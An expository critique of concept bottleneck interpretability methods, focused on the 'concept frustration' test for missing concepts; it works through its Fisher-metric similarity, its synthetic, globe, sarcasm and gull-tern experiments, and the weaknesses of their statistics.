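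To be selected, a feature must first be in the dictionary, since the method can't select one that the SAE didn't learn. It must also be common enough. If a unit has a code of 1 on *n* images, each with a remaining error of *r*, its score is *r*√*n*. In a set of 1,000 photographs, a texture on 20 of them with an error of 1 scores 4.5, while a bill colour on 500 of them with an error of 0.3 scores 6.7. The method therefore selects the bill colour first and may stop before it reaches the texture. Starting from the images with the largest errors helps a rare trait, but dropping units that appear in too few of those images works against it.

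The bottleneck also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognises gulls by the sand behind them, a sand unit will reduce the remaining error and the method will select it. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect such shortcuts to be easier to spot in a short list. That's likely for sand, which anyone can recognise in the photographs. A shortcut with no name, such as a slight difference between two cameras, would look much like the feather texture.

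## Using all three methods together to detect a missing concept

AnyBottle builds its list of concepts from scratch. Someone who already has a bottleneck with named concepts needs to know whether the list lacks a concept that matters. Parisini and colleagues proposed a test for this in a March 2026 preprint. They train a probe, a bottleneck and an SAE on the same activations, then look for an SAE atom that doesn't fit the way two named concepts relate to each other. They call this misfit "concept frustration".

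Their example is a person who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distance from the North Pole and its distance from the South Pole. Walking towards one pole means walking away from the other, so this person expects the distances to be opposites. But a diver who sinks into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once. On a globe of radius 1, the diver is on a smaller sphere inside the Earth, and the distances along that sphere add up to

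north + south = π × (1 − depth)

At any one depth the distances are exact opposites, but going deeper shortens both. The flat-Earther can't explain this without adding depth to the list. Parisini and colleagues compare this to the theory of relativity, which changed how physicists understood the relations between space, time and motion.

### Comparing directions by their effect on the probe

The concept cone comparison ignored the outcome, so it gave an atom for branches as much weight as one for bills. Parisini and colleagues instead compare directions by how they change the probe's prediction.

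They use the Fisher information metric, a standard measure of how much a small step changes a probability distribution. It averages the squared gradient of the log-probability over the possible outcomes. If the probe gives "gull" a probability of *p* and its score has the gradient *g*, the gradient of the log-probability is (1 − *p*)*g* for a gull and −*pg* for a tern. Weighting these by *p* and 1 − *p* gives

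*F*(*a*) = *p*(1 − *p*) *gg*ᵀ

where *gg*ᵀ is the matrix with *g*ᵢ*g*ⱼ in row *i* and column *j*. Under this metric, the squared length of a small step *v* is *p*(1 − *p*)(*g* · *v*)². A step that doesn't change the score has no length, however far it moves the activation. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the probe is undecided and only 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so photographs near the decision boundary count most.

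Parisini and colleagues average *F* over the training activations with *p* between 0.2 and 0.8. The similarity between a named direction *q* and an atom *d* is their cosine under this average, *F̄*:

*S*(*q*, *d*) = *q*ᵀ*F̄d* / √(*q*ᵀ*F̄q* × *d*ᵀ*F̄d*)

The same formula gives the similarity *Z* between two named directions.

The small invented probe from earlier had a gradient of (2, 0) for one photograph and (3, −1) for another. Suppose *p* is the same for both. A step of 1 along the first entry of the activation raises the two scores by 2 and 3, while a step along the second changes them by 0 and −1. The similarity between these steps is

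(2 × 0 + 3 × −1) / √((2² + 3²) × (0² + 1²)) = −0.83

The two steps are perpendicular in ordinary geometry, but they tend to push the prediction in opposite directions.

However, dividing by the lengths partly undoes the weighting by relevance. Suppose an atom for branches moves every score in the same pattern across photographs as an atom for bills, but only a thousandth as far. Both atoms then get exactly the same similarities.

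### A test of signs

Two named directions and an atom form a frustrated triple if

sign of *Z*(*q*₁, *q*₂) ≠ sign of *S*(*q*₁, *d*) × *S*(*q*₂, *d*)

The name comes from physics. If three tiny magnets can each point only up or down, and each tends to point the opposite way from the other two, at least two must still point the same way. Reversing a direction flips the signs of two of the three similarities, so it makes no difference whether the user names a concept "white upperparts" or "no white upperparts".

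The frustration score for a pair of named concepts is the largest value of |*S*(*q*₁, *d*) × *S*(*q*₂, *d*)| among the atoms that frustrate it, or 0 if there are none. A bottleneck's overall score is the average over all its pairs.

To see how this works, take an identity metric, which makes *S* the ordinary cosine. Put the named directions at 0 and 100 degrees in a plane, and the atom at 50 degrees:

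*Z* = cos 100° = −0.17

*S*(*q*₁, *d*) = *S*(*q*₂, *d*) = cos 50° = 0.64

The named directions point slightly away from each other, but the atom is similar to both. One similarity is negative and the other two are positive, so the triple is frustrated, and its score is 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41.

No atom could score higher with this pair, because the geometry of three vectors limits the score to

score ≤ (1 − |*Z*|)/2

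The preprint gives the score's range as 0 to 1, but the score can never exceed 0.5, and it comes close to 0.5 only when the named directions are nearly unrelated. When they are 170 degrees apart, the best atom scores less than 0.01. Conflicts involving two near-opposites would probably surprise people most, but their scores are always near zero.

"Contradiction", the word Parisini and colleagues use, also seems too strong. Magnets that can point only up or down can't satisfy conflicting constraints on their alignment, but vectors can point at 0, 50 and 100 degrees without contradiction. Many ordinary concepts are associated with two opposed ones, as "loud" is with both cheering and booing.

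### Why the probe can't be linear

A linear probe has the same gradient, *w*, for every photograph. The averaged metric is then a positive number times *ww*ᵀ, a matrix of rank one, which means that it registers movement along only one direction. The similarity becomes

*S*(*q*, *d*) = (*w* · *q*)(*w* · *d*) / (|*w* · *q*| |*w* · *d*|)

This is +1 if *q* and *d* move the score the same way and −1 if they move it opposite ways. Give each direction a sign *s*, which is +1 if it raises the score and −1 if it lowers it. Then

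*Z*(*q*₁, *q*₂) = *s*₁*s*₂

*S*(*q*₁, *d*) × *S*(*q*₂, *d*) = (*s*₁*s*_d)(*s*₂*s*_d) = *s*₁*s*₂

where *s*_d is the atom's sign, which cancels. The signs always agree, so the frustration score is zero whatever concept is missing.

The method therefore needs a non-linear probe whose gradient changes direction between photographs near the boundary. A hidden layer allows this but doesn't guarantee it. If the outcome can be read along a single direction, a well-trained probe will be close to linear and the score will be close to zero, even if the bottleneck's list lacks an important concept.

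### What a missing concept costs in accuracy

The earlier formula for the best accuracy from named concepts alone was ½ + (1/π) arctan √(*K*/*R*). Parisini and colleagues divide *K*, the part that the named concepts can predict, and *R*, the rest, into four terms plus noise:

*K* = *T*₁ + 2*T*₂ + *T*₃

*R* = *T*₄ + *σ*²

- *T*₁ is the signal in the named concepts themselves.
- *T*₂ is positive if the missing concepts' correlations with the named ones reinforce that signal, and negative if they work against it.
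- *T*₃ is the part of the missing concepts' signal that someone could predict from the named concepts.
- *T*₄ is the part of the missing concepts' signal that the named concepts can't predict.

The label noise has variance *σ*². Parisini and colleagues describe *T*₁ as known knowns, *T*₂ and *T*₃ as known unknowns, and *T*₄ as unknown unknowns.

Suppose there is one named concept and one missing concept, each with a task weight of 1. The named concept's variance, the missing concept's own variance (the part unrelated to the named concept) and the label noise are also 1. If the covariance between the concepts is *m*, then *T*₁ = 1, *T*₂ = *m*, *T*₃ = *m*² and *T*₄ = 1, so *K* = (1 + *m*)² and *R* = 2.

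| Covariance | *K* | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 75.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 69.6% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.8% |

The difference between the first and last rows comes entirely from *T*₂, because the other terms are the same. But this isn't frustration yet, because frustration requires two named concepts.

Suppose there are two named concepts with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. In the consistent case, the missing concept has a covariance of 0.5 with both. In the frustrated case, it has 0.5 with one and −0.5 with the other. Its own variance and the label noise are still 1. The best accuracy depends heavily on the task weights:

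| Weights (named, named, missing) | Consistent | Independent | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 82.5% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| 1, 1, −1 | 71.8% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| 1, −1, 1 | 71.8% | 69.6% | 80.4% |
| 1, −1, −1 | 71.8% | 69.6% | 50.0% |

Frustration can raise the best accuracy or reduce it to chance, depending on what counts as success in the task, so the formula doesn't imply that a frustrating concept always hurts a bottleneck. In the last row, accuracy falls to chance because the predictable part of the missing concept exactly cancels the signal in the named ones.

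### The globe experiment

Parisini and colleagues simulated the flat-Earth example 50 times for each geometry, with 8,000 locations per simulation. Each activation consisted of 64 numbers, produced by a random linear mixture of the two distances and depth, plus some noise. The bottleneck included only the distances. The task was to predict whether a treasure at each location was within 0.75 of a fixed point on the equator. The flat version used a disk, where depth had no effect on the distances.

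The average score was 0.126 on the flat Earth and 0.198 on the round one (*p* < 0.006). With ordinary cosines, the averages were 0.049 and 0.045, which did not differ significantly. Of the five windows tried for *p*, 0.2 to 0.8 gave the strongest result, but the direction of the difference was the same in all five.

The flat Earth scored 0.126, even though depth is unrelated to the distances there and shouldn't interfere with them. A user with a single bottleneck and a score of 0.126 therefore couldn't tell whether a concept was missing.

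The round Earth isn't clearly a frustrated case either. At any fixed depth, the distance to one pole rises as the distance to the other falls. But the simulation mixes all depths, and places near the centre are close to both poles, so the sampling procedure gives a correlation of about +0.14 between the two distances. Both distances correlate negatively with depth, so the signs are consistent. The signs conflict only if someone holds depth fixed, and the flat-Earther doesn't know about depth.

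Another problem with the task is that the distances and depth don't determine which side of the Earth the treasure is on. For any values of all three, at most half of the possible locations are within range, so no classifier can do better than always answering "no". That answer is right about 88% of the time on the flat Earth and 89% on the round one. The probes scored 87.6% and 89.4%, and the bottlenecks only 81.1% and 82.4%. A probe can still learn which places are more likely to be in range, so its gradient isn't meaningless, but it is hardly an accurate black box with knowledge that the bottleneck lacks.

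### Six hundred synthetic datasets

Parisini and colleagues had more control with the 600 simulated datasets. Each dataset had 50 concepts, and the bottleneck included between 10 and 40 of them. Each missing concept was either independent of the included concepts or correlated with two of them. The signs of those two correlations were either consistent with the correlation within the pair or in conflict with it. They also varied how much the outcome depended on the missing concepts. They used 60 settings, with ten random seeds for each.

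| Average | Independent | Consistent | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 93.5% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Bottleneck accuracy | 78.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Frustration score | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Score with ordinary cosines | 0.0076 | 0.0074 | 0.0080 |

The frustration score was highest where it should be, and the differences were highly significant. With ordinary cosines, the frustrated and consistent cases also differed (*p* = 0.011), but only slightly. Directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular, so the product of two cosines is usually tiny.

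But the score was also higher in the consistent case than in the independent one, even though neither case was frustrated. The score may increase with any correlation between named and missing concepts, and increase more when the signs conflict.

A more basic problem is that everything in this simulation is linear and Gaussian, so the true probability of the outcome depends on a single weighted sum of the activation. The gradient of the best possible probe would always point in the same direction, and its frustration score would be exactly zero in all three columns. The scores in the table must therefore come from differences between the trained probes and the best one. Those differences might depend on frustration for some reason, but they don't represent a missing concept.

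The bottlenecks' loss of accuracy is also hard to attribute to frustration. Parisini and colleagues say that frustration acts mainly through *T*₂, but *T*₂ averaged −0.3 in the consistent case and 0.4 in the frustrated one, compared with 251 for *T*₁. The difference between the two cases was not significant, and it was in the wrong direction to explain lower accuracy. *T*₃ is zero when the missing concepts are independent and was typically in the hundreds or thousands when they were correlated. The best possible accuracy should therefore usually have been higher in the correlated cases than in the independent one, but the measured accuracy was lower.

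Poor training is a likelier explanation. Parisini and colleagues measured how far the correlations among predicted concepts departed from the true ones:

*β* = |covariance of predicted concepts − true covariance| / |true covariance|

A bottleneck that gave every input the same concept scores would have a *β* of exactly 1. Trained bottlenecks averaged 26 in the independent case, 258 in the consistent case and 373 in the frustrated case. Yet the activations had 64 numbers for 50 concepts and little noise, so an ordinary least-squares fit could have recovered every named concept almost perfectly. Parisini and colleagues interpret the rise in *β* as a loss of interpretability under frustration. It may only show that their training procedure works poorly with correlated concepts, and fitting the concept layer by least squares would be a quick way to check.

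### Sarcastic headlines, gulls and terns

The tests on real data used one language task and one vision task. The language task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines from the activations of the language model DeBERTa. The named concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing concept was sentiment intensity. All three came from the outputs of another language model, and intensity was the reverse of that model's score for "neutral".

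The vision task was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs, using CLIP activations. The named concepts were "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape", and the missing one was "solid wing pattern".

| Task | Correlation of the named concepts | Missing concept's correlations with them |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Negative | Positive with both |
| Gulls and terns | Positive | Positive with "white upperparts", negative with "gull-like shape" |

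The correlations in both triples are frustrated. Parisini and colleagues trained one bottleneck on the two named concepts and another on all three, then compared both with the same SAE of 300 atoms. They scored only the shared pair, so the third concept could affect the score only by changing how the bottleneck represented the other two. They repeated this over ten folds, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time.

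| Task | Measure | Two concepts | Three concepts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Frustration score | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0488 |
| Sarcasm | With ordinary cosines | 0.0010 | 0.0013 | 0.49 |
| Sarcasm | Accuracy | 72.8% | 80.5% | 0.058 |
| Gulls and terns | Frustration score | 0.068 | 0.006 | 0.0488 |
| Gulls and terns | With ordinary cosines | 0.0072 | 0.0070 | 0.56 |
| Gulls and terns | Accuracy | 63.9% | 75.5% | 0.097 |

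Adding the third concept lowered the frustration score in both tasks, but the version of the score that uses ordinary cosines showed no difference. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the new concept reorganised how the bottleneck represented the old ones. Accuracy rose by 8 and 12 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

The scores with a concept missing, 0.045 and 0.068, are well below the 0.126 from the flat Earth, where nothing was frustrated. The settings are too different to compare directly, but the gap means a user has no obvious threshold for a worrying score.

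### How strong the evidence is

Both tasks gave *p* = 0.0488 because both had a rank total of 8 in the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the ten differences by size and adds up the ranks of those that go the unexpected way. With ten differences there are only 1,024 possible patterns of signs, so *p* can take only certain values, and 0.0488 (50/1,024) is the largest below the usual cutoff of 0.05. A rank total of 9 would have given 0.064.

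In the sarcasm task, a few folds also account for most of the effect. The mean difference was about 0.039, but the median was 0.003.

The ten folds aren't independent experiments, because any two training sets share eight-ninths of their data. If they were independent, two results at this level would still be fairly good evidence. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) advises against a paired *t*-test across folds because of this overlap. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) found that a different test based on folds gave too many false positives in simulations with no real effect.

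In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) with 50 differences from ten-fold splits, correcting a naive *t*-test for the overlap raises *p* from 0.000055 to 0.091. For a single run of ten folds, the same correction would make the standard error about 45% larger. The correction applies to a *t*-test rather than a Wilcoxon test, but even a small increase would push a *p*-value of 0.0488 above 0.05.

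The Wilcoxon test needs the ten differences to be independent, so overlap can be a problem even if, as *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) argues, it doesn't by itself make the average result of cross-validation more variable. An ordinary accuracy score at least comes from different photographs in each fold, but the frustration score comes from the three trained models and the training activations, so the held-out tenth doesn't affect it.

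Each bird bottleneck also got only about 60 weight updates, from 30 passes through about 800 training photographs in batches of 512. Its directions may therefore still have depended a good deal on its random starting weights. Training each bottleneck to convergence from several seeds would show how much of the difference remains.

### Three hundred chances to find a conflict

The score takes the maximum over all the frustrating atoms, so it tends to pick out values that are high by accident. If each of 300 atoms independently had a 1% chance of exceeding some value by accident, at least one would exceed it 95% of the time. Both bottlenecks were scored against the same dictionary, so this doesn't automatically favour either. But it makes a single score hard to interpret, and larger dictionaries will tend to produce higher scores.

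It's also unclear how much the SAE contributes. In the example with named directions at 0 and 100 degrees, any dictionary with an atom near 50 degrees gets a score of about 0.41, whether or not that atom represents a concept. If the probe's gradient varies along only a few directions, 300 arbitrary atoms may well include one close to the best position. The score would then depend mainly on *Z*, the relation between the two named directions, which doesn't involve the SAE. Random directions did surprisingly well in the tests of concept cones, so they would be a sensible control here. If they gave the same drop when the third concept was added, the test wouldn't need an SAE.

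The study also lacks a control for the third concept. Adding any concept to a jointly trained bottleneck changes its training, so the score might also fall after adding an irrelevant trait, or one that fits the other two concepts.

Leakage could produce a difference too. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained bottlenecks with complete and incomplete concept sets on five datasets, at three strengths of concept supervision. Leakage was higher with the incomplete set in 14 of the 15 comparisons. A bottleneck without "solid wing pattern" may therefore encode information about it in the scores for "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape", which would change their directions. This could either raise or lower the frustration score, but measuring leakage in both bottlenecks would help separate the two effects.

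### Detection is not yet discovery

In both real tasks, the concept was "unnamed" only in the second sense, meaning that it was missing from the bottleneck's list. Parisini and colleagues used the concept's labels to check that it formed a frustrated triple with the named concepts. The tests check whether the score falls when a user adds the right concept, which is easier than finding that concept.

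For discovery, the important output is the atom that produced the score. The bird results would be much stronger if that atom responded to solid wing patterns, but Parisini and colleagues report only the size of the conflict. A user could check this by comparing the atom's codes with the dataset's existing labels for "solid wing pattern" and every other trait. If the atom tracked sand, the score would have detected something quite different from the removed concept.

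Someone without labels would have to name the atom and test the name with new annotations, as in HypotheSAEs, before adding the concept to the bottleneck. They could use the frustration score to choose which of the 300 atoms to look at first. No study seems to have compared the score with simpler methods, such as picking the atom that best predicts the bottleneck's errors.

Synthetic benchmarks would allow a stricter test. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) includes a robot task in which the bottleneck is known to lack one concept, the shape of the robot's feet. Knowing this made it possible to trace each model's failure to a cause. Concept embedding models, for example, encoded the foot shape but made little use of it. Researchers could remove one concept at a time from such a task, compute the frustration score, and count how often the highest-scoring atom matched the removed concept. They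 could also compute the score with nothing removed to measure how often it falsely indicates a missing concept.

No one appears to have independently replicated the frustration study or published a reply to it yet. Parisini and colleagues have released their code and data, so the missing controls should be easy to run.

The idea is still promising for concepts that have no word, because the score doesn't depend on an atom's name. An atom for the faint texture on a gull's feathers could score as highly as one for black wing tips, but only if it conflicted with a pair of named traits. If the texture were unrelated to every trait on the list, it wouldn't form a frustrated triple, and the user's only sign of a missing concept would be that the probe predicts better than the bottleneck.
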